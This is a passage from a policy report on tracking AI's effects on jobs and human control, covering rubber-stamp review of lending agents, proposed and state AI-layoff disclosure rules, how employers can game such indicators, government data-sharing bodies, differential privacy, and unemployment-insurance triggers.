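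Time and clicks are still weak evidence of attention, because an officer can leave a document open without reading it. How often the officer overrules the agent is also ambiguous, since a rate near zero could mean that the officer has stopped checking the agent's work or that the agent is nearly always right.

Planted errors would help tell these apart. Airports already test X-ray screeners by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. The bank could add 20 invented applications, each with a plainly wrong recommendation, to the officer's work over a month. If the officer caught four, the effective review rate would be about 20%, even though a person had approved every decision. With 20 tests, the true rate could be from roughly 6% to 44%, so the bank would need to combine results from many officers before it reported a trend.

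Part of this record already exists for mortgage lending. In 2018, US regulators began requiring most mortgage lenders to report the recommendation of any automated underwriting system along with their own final decision. Regulators can compare the two to see how often lenders depart from the system's recommendation. Outsiders can't, because the public version of the data leaves the recommendation out.

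The method would also work for hiring, but the record has to start with the agent's first rejection. If an agent rejects 980 of 1,000 applicants and a manager carefully examines the remaining 20, a record that started with the manager's decision would show excellent human control but leave out the agent's 980 rejections. The planted cases should include strong candidates whom the agent has wrongly screened out.

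Finally, the credit officer's discretion may have passed to another person. The executive who sets the risk limits now shapes thousands of loans that officers used to judge one by one. If the executive can explain and change those limits, people still control the bank's lending, although fewer of them do. If an agent also proposes the limits each quarter and the executive signs them without reading them, the bank is much closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The same four questions therefore apply to the limits as well as the loans.

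## Employer reports of AI layoffs, and how reported figures are gamed

Payroll records, job advertisements and tax receipts don't show why an employer cut a job, but the employer usually knows. The simplest way to find out whether AI was the reason is to ask, and lawmakers in Congress and several states want to require employers to answer. But many layoffs have more than one cause, and employers can have reasons to exaggerate or hide AI's role.

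### What the federal bill would ask

In November 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to collect such answers every quarter. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), or S. 3108, would apply to federal agencies and publicly traded companies. The Labor Department would have 180 days to decide which other companies to include. Each employer would report four numbers for its US operations:

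- people it laid off
- people it hired
- posts it decided not to fill
- people it is retraining

Each number would include only changes "substantially due" to AI, a phrase the bill doesn't define. Suppose an insurer with 100 claims clerks receives 10% fewer claims in the same quarter that AI takes over the work of 10 clerks, and it lays off 20 people. It could report 10 AI layoffs, none if it considers the drop in claims the main cause, or 20 if it would have kept everyone through the slump had AI not been available. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026) questions the value of totals from many employers that each interpret the phrase in their own way.

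The bill counts a layoff only if AI replaced or automated the work of the people laid off. A company that lays people off to pay for new data centers has cut jobs because of AI in an ordinary sense, but it would not have to report those layoffs.

Including unfilled posts is the bill's best feature, because employers seem to adjust mainly by hiring less. However, a post counts only if someone held it during the previous quarter. If an insurer's clerk leaves in January and the insurer decides in July not to replace them, it can leave the post out because nobody held it from April to June. Posts that a growing company never creates don't count either, and these made up much of the reduced hiring that Anthropic's clients described.

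### Five months from layoff to publication

Employers would have 30 days after the end of each quarter to report, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) would have 60 days after the end of the quarter to publish. For someone who loses a job on New Year's Day, the latest dates would be:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 1 | the employer lays the person off |
| March 31 | the quarter ends |
| April 30 | deadline for the employer's report |
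| May 30 | deadline for publication |

A layoff on January 1 could take 149 days to appear in the department's summary, by which time the BLS would normally have published its monthly jobs reports for January to April. A layoff on March 31 would take at most 60 days to appear. The lag could also be three months longer, because the bill requires the department to summarize the reports it receives "during the quarter". Employers would send most of their reports for January to March in April, so on a literal reading those reports would go into the next summary, due at the end of August.

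The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026), which two Democrats and a Republican introduced in June as H.R. 9352, has the same provisions. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, still described the legislation as a proposal on December 3. PolicySoup lists both the Senate bill (*AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*) and the House bill as in committee. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first. A rival Senate bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff but otherwise rely on companies to share data voluntarily, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

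### New York's checkbox

State and federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) laws require larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. Since March 2025, New York's notice form has included a checkbox for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology. New York requires 90 days' notice, so its notices could provide lead time that the federal bill would not.

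Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counted more than 750 layoff notices from 162 employers in the first year of the state's AI checkbox. The notices covered nearly 28,300 workers, and none listed AI. In the first 11 months of 2025, US companies publicly blamed AI for 4.7% of the job cuts they announced. The same share of the New York layoffs would be about 1,300 workers. A few large companies make most such announcements, which makes zero less surprising, but it is still suspicious.

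Part of the explanation may be that AI caused few mass layoffs in New York. In a New York Fed survey of firms in the region, very few reported layoffs because of AI, though some had cut back on hiring, according to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. Those firms had less reason to hide AI layoffs because the survey, unlike a public filing, didn't tie their names to particular layoffs.

The form itself may also be part of the explanation. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) points out that the state changed the form without changing the underlying law. Employers may therefore be unsure whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, and whether AI must be the only cause or just one of several.

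Many layoffs also don't require notice. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) lists the main thresholds as 250 full-time employees laid off, or 25 if they are at least a third of those at the site. An insurer with 200 people in one office could dismiss 60 of them, or 30%, without filing a notice, and a hiring freeze would never require one.

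Other states are trying similar rules. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. California's will start in July 2027, with a quarterly public summary, but Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the existing size thresholds and penalties stay the same. New York's legislature has gone further by passing a bill that would require annual AI reports from businesses with more than 50 employees, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill's sponsors have since urged the governor to sign it. One New York proposal, described by National Law Review, would also include questions about human oversight of AI. Those questions bear more directly on human power than S. 3108 does, since it covers only jobs and training.

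### The monthly count of layoffs blamed on AI

Companies mention AI much more often in public. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts US employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. Its count is among the fastest signals, with the November 2026 figures published on December 3.

Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives the latest figures on AI job cuts. The March figure comes from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*, and the November 2025 figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

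| Month | Cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 9% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 25% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

A few large announcements dominate the monthly count of layoffs attributed to AI, so it can jump sharply. It rose sixteenfold between October and November, and AI's real effect on employment can't have grown that much. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) reports that consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November and that Ohio led all states with 15,790. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble announced a plan that month to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, citing AI as one reason, according to Human Resources Director. The report gives no separate figure for the company, but its plan may account for much of the increase. If so, the November figure consists largely of jobs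 that are due to disappear over the next four years. That would be useful advance warning, but announced cuts don't always happen.

The yearly figures are steadier. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose faster than the count, from 4.7% to 21%, because the total fell by 41%. Much of that fall came from government, which had announced hundreds of thousands of cuts in 2025. If the total had stayed the same, AI's share would have been 12%.

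Challenger's count also covers only a small part of the labor market. US employers usually dismiss about 1.7 million people a month, while Challenger has recorded an average of 63,000 announced cuts a month this year. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Lightcast economist Elena Magrini rejected the idea that AI is replacing workers in large numbers, saying the labor data don't show it. The count is more useful as a record of what companies choose to say about AI, which may be worth tracking for its own sake.

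### Why employers misreport in both directions

A company that is losing customers looks weak when it lays people off. If it says AI now does their work, the same layoffs can look like progress, and investors may reward it. Critics call this AI-washing. Representative Steven Horsford, who sponsored the House bill, said that too many companies use AI "as cover to push workers out" (Horsford's office, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who posts as random walker, argues that AI-washing explains the belief that AI is replacing software engineers, and cites New York's empty checkboxes as evidence.

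Companies that sell AI have an additional motive to credit it with job cuts, because the claim advertises their product. The chief executive of Salesforce, which sells AI agents, said they had allowed the company to cut its customer service staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, CIO Dive reports. The claim may still be true, and customer service cuts are among the easier ones to attribute to AI, because the agents took over conversations that people used to handle.

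With other audiences, companies have reasons to deny AI's role. Rob Atkinson, who heads a technology policy think tank, called the reports that S. 3108 would require "a scarlet letter" and predicted that companies would be attacked for filing them. Listed companies would be more exposed, because the bill directs the BLS to publish the underlying data and provides confidentiality only for companies that aren't publicly traded. Kertai (2025) argues in *The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act Will Only Create Confusion* that some companies might even delay using AI to avoid appearing in such data. A tax on companies that profit from displacing workers, an idea behind the *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) from Sen. Mark Kelly's office, would also give companies a financial reason to deny AI's role.

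A company can give conflicting accounts of AI's role in its layoffs. In early 2024, the chief executive of United Parcel Service (UPS) said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers. Fortune (2024) called this a "two-step", in which companies show investors how much AI saves while avoiding linking it directly to job cuts.

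Statements in annual reports are probably more reliable than either, because securities law punishes companies for misleading investors. Oracle acknowledges in its latest report that its use of AI has reduced its workforce, according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. But the quoted sentence doesn't specify how many of the 21,000 jobs Oracle cut in a year were lost to AI. AI's true share of layoffs probably lies between New York's zero and Challenger's 21%, a range too wide to base a policy on.

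### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law states that a measure stops measuring well when people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. Here, the pressure to distort an indicator would come from a tax, a rule or bad publicity that depended on it.

Employers could make a count of AI layoffs misleading without lying. Suppose a government taxes AI layoffs, and an insurer wants to go from 100 clerks to 70. If a fifth of its clerks leave each year, a hiring freeze gets it there in under two years without any layoffs. The insurer truthfully reports no AI layoffs and pays no tax, even though it has cut 30 jobs.

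The other signals have similar weaknesses:

| Signal | What an employer could do | What the signal would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff reports | freeze hiring, or call the cuts a restructuring | jobs lost as people leave |
| Payroll records | give the remaining clerks new job titles | the decline of the old occupation |
| Job advertisements | keep advertising posts it won't fill | the hiring freeze |
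| AI usage records | buy the same model through a cloud company | the growth in AI use |
| Business payments | buy AI as part of a larger software contract | how much of the bill is for AI |
| Tax receipts | pay larger bonuses to the staff who remain | the lost wages |
| Labor share | record profits in a foreign subsidiary | some of the owners' income |
| Approval records | have a person approve every case unread | the loss of human judgment |

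Some of these tricks are much more likely than others. Changing a job title costs nothing, while few employers would pay extra bonuses just to hide a fall in tax receipts. No single employer could noticeably change the national labor share, although profit shifting by many multinationals can distort it. Tax receipts and the labor share are therefore the hardest signals to game, but they are also among the least useful for identifying AI as a cause.

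Replacing employees with contractors can instead make job losses to AI look larger than they are. If the insurer dismisses 30 clerks and rehires them as freelancers, payroll records show 30 lost jobs although people still do all the work. An employer might do this to save on benefits, and AI would be a convenient excuse.

Moving work abroad is harder to classify. The insurer might close an office of 30 American clerks and open one in Manila, where five people supervise AI agents that do the same work. It could truthfully report that it had relocated the department, even though AI is the reason five people are enough.

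People also inflate measures of AI use. *Human Resources Director* reports that Amazon employees manipulated an internal usage leaderboard. When employers reward staff for using AI, recorded use can rise even if AI does no more useful work. Token counts are especially easy to inflate.

### Defenses and what they cost

Random audits would make lying riskier. An auditor could read the plans and budgets that managers wrote before a layoff, then ask the dismissed workers who or what does their work now. The more likely a company is to get caught, the smaller the fine needed to deter it. Suppose a false report saves a company $2 million in tax. If the government audits one company in 50 and an audit exposes a lie half the time, the chance of getting caught is 1%, and a fine would have to exceed $200 million to make lying unprofitable. If the government audits one company in five, the fine would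 only have to exceed $20 million.

Auditing a fifth of the roughly 4,000 listed US companies each year, at an assumed $100,000 each, would cost $80 million a year, more than the BLS wants for modernizing its household survey. Audits could also damage other statistics. Only 42% of employers in the BLS payroll survey respond now, and more might refuse if the BLS could also investigate them, so a different agency should do the auditing.

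Comparing employers' layoff reports with payroll-tax records would be cheaper, because employers already report workers' wages to the states every quarter. If a company reported five AI layoffs while its workforce fell by 400, the gap would give an auditor a reason to investigate. Like other payroll data, these records are hard to falsify, but they arrive months late, leave out most contractors and don't show why a job ended.

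Most of these records don't show occupations either. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center asked Congress to add occupations to the records, according to Roll Call. Analysts could then see whether the 400 missing workers were claims clerks or cleaners. Employers would have to change their payroll systems and agree on job codes, which would burden small companies more than large ones. The records would also reveal more about each worker.

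Palagashvili also proposed linking companies' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages. This has a major advantage over S. 3108 because a company could answer in confidence and would not have to decide what caused each layoff. Researchers would instead compare companies that use AI with those that don't. The drawback is that nobody could use the answers to tax or shame a particular company. In March 2026, Warner, Hawley and seven other senators suggested adding questions about AI-related hires, job postings and layoffs to a monthly BLS survey, according to *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI’s Impact* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. This would be faster than quarterly reports, but employers would still have to judge what caused each layoff.

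Another defense is to combine indicators that are hard to manipulate at the same time. For example, an insurer that replaces clerks with contractors lowers its payroll count but raises its payments to outside staff. If it hides its AI use by buying it through a cloud company, its cloud bill goes up.

Combining indicators can also reduce false alarms. Suppose three indicators each detect 90% of the years in which serious displacement begins but also give a false alarm in 10% of other years. If their errors are unrelated, requiring at least two indicators to agree before raising an alarm would catch 97% of the displacement years and give a false alarm in only 3% of the others. If serious displacement begins in one year out of 20, about one alarm in three would be false, compared with two in three for a single indicator. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because a recession affects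 hiring, pay and business spending at once, so the errors would be related. A combined rule may also have to wait for slower data, and it is harder to explain to the public.

Penalties are the easiest defense to write into a law, but S. 3108 contains none. One of the New York proposals would fine employers up to $10,000 a day for willful violations and make them ineligible for state grants for five years. Penalties could, however, lead employers to overreport AI layoffs. Since the 1980s, California has required businesses to warn people about exposure to certain harmful chemicals, and many post warnings where the danger is slight because a sign costs less than a lawsuit. If the law punished only employers that failed to mention AI, many would tick the box on every notice, and the results would be as uninformative as New York's zero. Penalties work better for things an auditor can check, such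 as a missing report or a false headcount, than for an employer's opinion about why a job ended.

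## Who may see the data: the UK's AI Economics Institute and the limits of privacy

Private companies own most real-time economic data and can usually stop sharing it whenever they like. The US Federal Reserve had worked with the payroll company ADP since 2018, and its economists used ADP's data for a weekly measure of employment that covered about 20% of private-sector workers, according to GlobeSt's *Fed Loses Key Employment Data as ADP Ends Access* (2025). ADP stopped sharing the data in late August 2025. A government shutdown then halted the official jobs report, and by late October, Fortune (2025) reported, the Fed was preparing an interest rate decision with almost no economic data.

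It is unclear why ADP stopped supplying data to the Fed. Bloomberg's *Fed’s Loss of ADP Labor Statistics Adds to Data Vacuum* (2025) reports that the supply stopped after an August 28 speech in which Fed governor Christopher Waller referred to the data, and GlobeSt repeats a claim that ADP disliked the publicity. But Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, had acknowledged the arrangement in 2019, so publicity alone seems not to explain it fully. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) asked ADP to explain itself and to make the data public. ADP did begin publishing a weekly national figure, but its chief economist declined to discuss why it had stopped supplying the Fed, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *ADP Rolls Out Weekly U.S. Payrolls After Halting Data to Fed*. The weekly figure is useful to the public, but nobody outside ADP can break it down by age or occupation, as an early warning about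 AI would require.

### The UK's AI Economics Institute

The British government set up the AI Economics Institute in June 2026, partly to get regular access to data of this kind. The government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes it as a joint research body of the Treasury (the finance ministry) and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. The institute supplies evidence to the departments that make policy but does not make policy itself.

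This position gives the institute's analysts a direct route to ministers, but it puts them close to people who want a particular answer, since the government is counting on AI for growth. The institute plans to publish "selected analysis", so it could withhold unwelcome results from the public. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), by contrast, announces its release dates in advance and publishes its figures regardless of what they show.

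According to the UK government's prospectus for the institute, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), analysts will list existing surveys and government records, look for ways to fill the gaps with private data such as AI usage records, and explore linking the two. They also plan dashboards for government departments, with results by region, industry and demographic group.

Linking the data sources is the most promising part, because each lacks something that another has. The tax authority knows every employee's pay but not their occupation. LinkedIn, whose data the institute inherited from an older government unit, has job titles but only for its members. An AI company knows which tasks its customers delegate but not whether anyone lost a job. If an AI company supplied each business customer's monthly use, and the tax authority supplied those businesses' employee counts by age group, analysts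 could match the two by company registration number. They could then compare hiring at heavy users with hiring at similar firms. The Danish central bank's study worked much the same way, but this version could run every month.

So far, the tax authority and the ONS are only due to explore with the institute what data they could make available. The Tony Blair Institute's *Building a Future-Ready Evidence Base in the UK* welcomed the plan for the AI Economics Institute but warned that it would need robust data to be effective. The paper also called for the ONS to adopt commercial data faster for its main economic statistics.

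Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a joint statement with the government when the institute opened. They committed to "close collaboration" and to sharing insights about AI use in the UK, building on what they already publish. A working group was due by the end of June. The statement doesn't specify a dataset, schedule or level of detail, so a company could meet its commitment by giving only occasional presentations.

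The UK government has a separate agreement with employers, the *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026). Its 37 signatories, including HSBC, BT and Rolls-Royce, commit to sharing aggregated data on how they use AI. They may also describe how they are supporting staff and redesigning work. Each firm controls what it provides. Many of the signatories are banks, telecoms companies and software sellers, some of which sell AI themselves, and none is a supermarket chain, hospital or care provider. The signatories are due to meet again this month to review progress. If they have supplied case studies instead of comparable numbers, the institute will know how some firms use AI but will have no data series to track.

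The government has said it won't force companies to share data. *AI and the workforce* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, reports that some businesses still worry this light-touch approach will become more demanding.

### The American hub

President Trump's AI Action Plan told the Labor Department in July 2025 to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub with the government's main statistical agencies. Before it opened, GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, suggested how it could work. GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, which the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) also published, makes four proposals:

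- agreements with AI developers to share anonymized usage statistics
- agreements with payroll and hiring companies, such as ADP and Indeed
- new questions about AI in federal surveys of households and businesses
- a volunteer committee of economists to analyze the combined data and publish regular forecasts

GovAI wants AI usage statistics that researchers can link to employment and pay by occupation. This protects privacy better than linking data on individual firms, because nobody has to reveal which companies use AI, but it is less informative. If AI use and job losses both rose among claims clerks, researchers couldn't tell whether the insurers using AI were the ones cutting jobs.

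By July 2026 the hub had 41 founding partners, listed on the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page. Together they hold nearly every kind of private record useful for early warning. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have usage logs, Workday and UKG process payrolls, Indeed, Lightcast and LinkedIn have job advertisements, and Ramp and Mastercard have payment records. Two important companies, Anthropic and ADP, were not on the list.

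In April, an official told FedScoop that many of the companies had never shared such data with the federal government (*Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*, 2026). The department also plans to develop scenarios for different levels of AI impact. In August, acting labor secretary Keith Sonderling said the department had signed memorandums of understanding with several technology companies and would make the findings public (Axios, *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, 2026). He explained that "the government does not have the data".

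That is true of AI usage but less true of employment. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the Census Bureau already links workers to employers through Social Security numbers and quarterly wage records. The linked data arrive four to six months late, so a faster private source would still help, and researchers could later check it against the official records.

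Sonderling expects AI mostly to help people in their jobs and to create new ones. An official with that expectation can still oversee honest statistics, but it is a reason to settle the hub's definitions and publication dates before any results arrive. Roll Call reports that the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would write the hub into law, which would make it harder for a later administration to close. Under the bill's text, the department would have to ask for public comment within 45 days of enactment.

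### What the Brussels workshop asked for

The EU has no equivalent body. In June 2026 two think tanks, the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute, brought economists, civil servants and campaigners together in Brussels to decide what such a body should measure. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) reports that the participants gave the highest priority to junior job vacancies, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in firm structure due to AI, and the labor share of GDP.

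The participants acknowledged that these indicators differ greatly in reliability and in how well they can identify AI as a cause. Firm structure is the most interesting choice because it could include who supervises and who approves, and so reflect power as well as jobs, but no statistical office has a standard measure of it.

Goodger and Wierzbicka also want the law to require AI companies to give researchers access to usage data. Current evidence on adoption comes from what people and businesses report about themselves, which researchers could check against the usage data. Goodger and Wierzbicka would put the new body in the European Commission's employment department, with live dashboards instead of occasional reports. The Commission has so far committed to an expert group that will look at scenarios and tools for early warning.

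The EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent. It lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, but only to study the risks that the act covers, such as illegal content or harm to elections. The act does not list job losses among these risks.

### Voluntary supply or a duty to report

Voluntary data sharing is quick to set up because no legislature has to pass a law. A cooperative company can also explain its categories and warn analysts when a new product will distort those categories. Companies may answer more candidly if their answers can't lead to a fine.

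The biggest weakness is that companies choose whether to take part. The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*, a briefing from a business research group, points out that firms with sensitive workforce changes may decline. Suppose 60 of 100 equally large insurers increase their clerical staff by 2%, and the other 40 cut theirs by 10%. On average, clerical staff falls by 2.8%. If 50 of the growing insurers share their data but only 10 of the shrinking ones do, the shared data show no average change.

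AI companies' commercial interests make this worse. Goodger and Wierzbicka argue that these companies gain more from the belief that workplace AI is inevitable than from transparency, and note that they hire leading economists and publish forecasts and policy proposals. High usage figures impress investors, while evidence of lost jobs invites taxes and regulation. A company that can choose what to publish may therefore report that use is growing and leave out what AI replaced. This motive doesn't prove that anyone has distorted the figures. Anthropic has published some awkward results, including that its engineers could only ever read a small part of their agents' output. But Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* (2025) is probably right that private firms' conflicting goals prevent their data from replacing official statistics.

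A duty to report would bring in reluctant companies and prevent a supplier from leaving as ADP did. Similar duties already exist. US companies have to answer the Census Bureau's annual economic survey, so GovAI's proposal to add AI spending to that survey would create a modest duty without a new law. In Britain, a 2017 law lets the ONS require medium-sized and large companies to hand over data it needs for official statistics. It is less clear whether this power covers logs that an American AI company keeps abroad.

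The best argument against a reporting duty is that a law has to specify what companies must count. A law drafted in 2023 might have required the number of chatbot conversations, and companies could have complied while their customers moved to AI agents. A duty on AI providers would also miss firms that run freely downloadable models on their own computers. A narrow duty seems the best compromise. The largest providers would file a short monthly table, the statistical office could update the definitions, and more detailed access would stay voluntary. Any system, voluntary or not, would need standard definitions. Carol Rogers, who directs a business research center in Indiana, asked senators for them in July so that analysts can "compare apples to apples".

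### How a table can expose a person or a company

Removing names doesn't make records anonymous. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in hospital records without names by matching birth date, sex and postal code to a voter list. Payroll data are open to the same attack. If a town has only one 23-year-old actuary, a table of employment by town, age and occupation shows whether that person still has a job.

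A reader can also learn private information by comparing two tables that look harmless on their own. Suppose an office's 12 clerks have combined annual pay of $600,000 in May, and the 11 who remain in June have combined annual pay of $545,000. If nobody's pay changed, the clerk who left was earning $55,000. Statistical offices therefore hide figures for small groups, as Anthropic does in its usage index. They often have to hide figures for some larger groups too, because a reader could otherwise find the hidden figures by subtracting the visible ones from the total.

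Trade secrets cause a similar problem. Suppose an industry spends $100 million on AI, of which one firm spends $80 million and its main rival $15 million. The rival can subtract its own spending from the total and conclude that the leader spends at most $85 million, close to the actual $80 million. Statistical offices usually withhold totals that one firm dominates. Since a few firms account for most AI spending, withholding them could hide the industries where AI is spreading fastest.

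### Confidentiality and data protection law

US statistical agencies that collect data under a promise of confidentiality may by law use it only for statistics, and an official who knowingly discloses it can go to prison for up to five years. British law also makes it a crime to disclose confidential information that the ONS holds. These protections encourage honest answers, but they stop an agency from passing a company's answers to tax inspectors. A national total could still trigger a policy that applies to everyone, but a tax on particular companies would need another source of data. A British company that gave data directly to the AI Economics Institute rather than the ONS would be protected only by general law and the terms it agreed with the institute.

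The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who is reasonably identifiable. It usually still applies when names are replaced with codes, but it doesn't cover truly anonymous totals. It lets companies reuse personal data for research and statistics if they take precautions, such as using no more than the study needs. Chat logs are especially sensitive because people write about their health, colleagues and clients.

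Data from business customers is also difficult to share, because an AI company usually processes their requests on their behalf and can't freely use the contents for its own purposes. Access to API records, which contain much of the evidence of automation, may therefore need the customers' agreement. A legal duty to share the data would help, because the GDPR accepts a legal obligation as grounds for processing personal data, and the UK kept broadly similar rules after it left the EU. A company that worries about privacy law may find such a duty safer than sharing voluntarily.

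### Adding noise to small groups

Differential privacy is the addition of calibrated random noise to published statistics, so that they reveal almost nothing about whether any one person is in the data. A parameter, usually written ε (epsilon), sets the strength of the protection. For any two datasets that differ by one person, and for any result that might be published from them:

probability of the result with the person ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without the person

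The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one person's data can make a result at most 10.5% more likely. A reader of the published figure therefore learns very little about that person.

Statisticians can protect a count by adding a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at zero. Adding or removing one person changes a count by 1, and hiding that change requires an average error of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the published count is off by 10 people on average, however large the group is.

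Repeated publication weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. Someone who stays in the data for a year of monthly counts at 0.1 has a total of 1.2. To keep the yearly total at 0.1, the office has to use 0.1/12 each month, which raises the average error to 120 people:

| People in the group | Average error, one count a year | Average error, monthly counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.12% |
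| 1,000 | 1% | 12% |
| 40 | 25% | 300% |

Suppose a town has 40 young claims clerks, and 10 of them lose their jobs between two counts. Even if each count is off by only 10 people on average, the published number has more than a one-in-four chance of going up. With the same error, a loss of 1,000 jobs in a group of 100,000 would be obvious.

A statistical office could choose weaker protection, such as ε = 1. The average error would then be one person, but one person's presence could make a result 2.7 times as likely. The US Census Bureau chose much weaker protection, with a total ε of almost 20, for the 2020 census figures that states use to draw electoral districts. Some researchers still found the data for small areas too noisy. Hiding a whole company takes far more noise than hiding a person. At ε = 0.1, hiding whether a firm with 500 workers is in the data would require an average error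 of 5,000 people.

This is a serious problem for early warning, because displacement by AI would probably begin in small groups, such as beginners in one occupation at the few firms that adopted a new agent first, and data on small groups is the hardest to publish. By the time the affected group is large enough for noise not to matter, much of the lead time may be gone. Combining similar groups helps if the harm is widespread. Fifty towns with 40 young clerks each have 2,000 between them, so an average error of 10 is only 0.5% of the total. But if one town lost 10 clerks and the others lost none, the combined figure would also fall by 0.5%, and nobody could distinguish the loss from noise.

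### Secure research rooms and calculations at the data holder

Researchers can avoid some of these limits by working with the exact records in a secure research center, where they could see, for example, that the number of clerks had fallen from 40 to 30. The US Census Bureau and its partners run such centers, and the ONS has a similar service that approved researchers can often use remotely. Researchers can't take copies of the data, and staff check the results before release.

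Approval can take months, which would defeat the purpose of a fast indicator. A permanent team with standing approval could run the same analysis every month and avoid most of the delay. It would still face limits on what it could release, so it might detect a problem it couldn't describe in detail. Telling only ministers would leave the public dependent on the government to act on a warning nobody else could see. The team could instead publish a vaguer finding, for example that employment of young clerks had fallen sharply in at least one region.

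The AI Economics Institute could also send the calculation to the data. It could write a program that counts automated tasks by occupation, and an AI company could run it on its own logs and return only the totals. The conversations would never leave the company, which would reduce the legal risk and the harm from a leak. But the institute would have to trust that the company had run the program on all its logs. An independent auditor could compare the totals with the company's billing records, which are harder to falsify because customers have copies of their own bills.

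Several companies can use cryptography to combine their data without any of them revealing its own. In the simplest version, one insurer adds a secret number, say 500, to its count of automated jobs, and another subtracts the same number from its count. Each submitted figure is meaningless alone, but the two add up to the correct total. Employers in Boston have used a more secure form of this technique to measure pay gaps between men and women without disclosing their payrolls.

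A related technique could match an AI company's customers with the tax authority's list of employers without either side sharing its list. The results would still need added noise or a minimum group size, because an exact total for three firms can reveal information about individual firms even if it was calculated securely. Errors would also be harder to find. If the AI company listed a bank under its parent company and the tax authority listed the bank's branches separately, the match would fail, and neither side could check the other's records to see why.

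## Automatic triggers in unemployment insurance: the record

AI companies and politicians now propose triggers for AI policy, and US unemployment insurance has used them for more than half a century. Most states pay an unemployed worker benefits for up to 26 weeks. Since 1970, the Extended Benefits program has added weeks when unemployment in a state passes a set level, without a new vote. The program has rarely started in time, so Congress has also passed emergency extensions in every recession since the early 1980s.

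### Why Extended Benefits starts late and unevenly

The formulas use two unemployment rates. The total rate is the familiar one from the household survey. The insured rate counts only people who are claiming regular benefits, as a share of the jobs that unemployment insurance covers. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese (2019), in *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, set out the rules:

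| Trigger | Level | Comparison with the same period in earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | insured rate of at least 5% | at least 120% of the average of the last two years | 13 |
| Optional | insured rate of at least 6% | none | 13 |
| Optional | total rate of at least 6.5% | at least 110% of the rate in either of the last two years | 13 |
| Optional | total rate of at least 8% | at least 110% of the rate in either of the last two years | 20 |

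The insured rate is low partly because most unemployed people don't receive benefits. Only 28% did in 2018. Among people unemployed for a short enough time to qualify, the share receiving benefits ranged from 10.8% in North Carolina to 63.4% in New Jersey. If this group made up 8% of the workforce in both states, the insured rate would be roughly 5.1% in New Jersey, just enough for the mandatory trigger, and 0.9% in North Carolina. A state that makes benefits hard to get is therefore less likely to reach the trigger. The mandatory threshold used to be lower, at 4%, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff data and materials on unemployment compensation* (1974).

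The total rate avoids this problem, and it triggered nearly all the activations between 2008 and 2013. But states normally pay half the cost of Extended Benefits, which discourages them from adopting the optional triggers. Except from 2009 to 2013, when the federal government paid the full cost, no more than 11 states had ever adopted a total-rate trigger by the time Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese wrote. All but 12 states had adopted the 6% insured trigger, according to NELP's *Background Paper on The Federal Extended Benefits* (2015), but few ever reach that rate.

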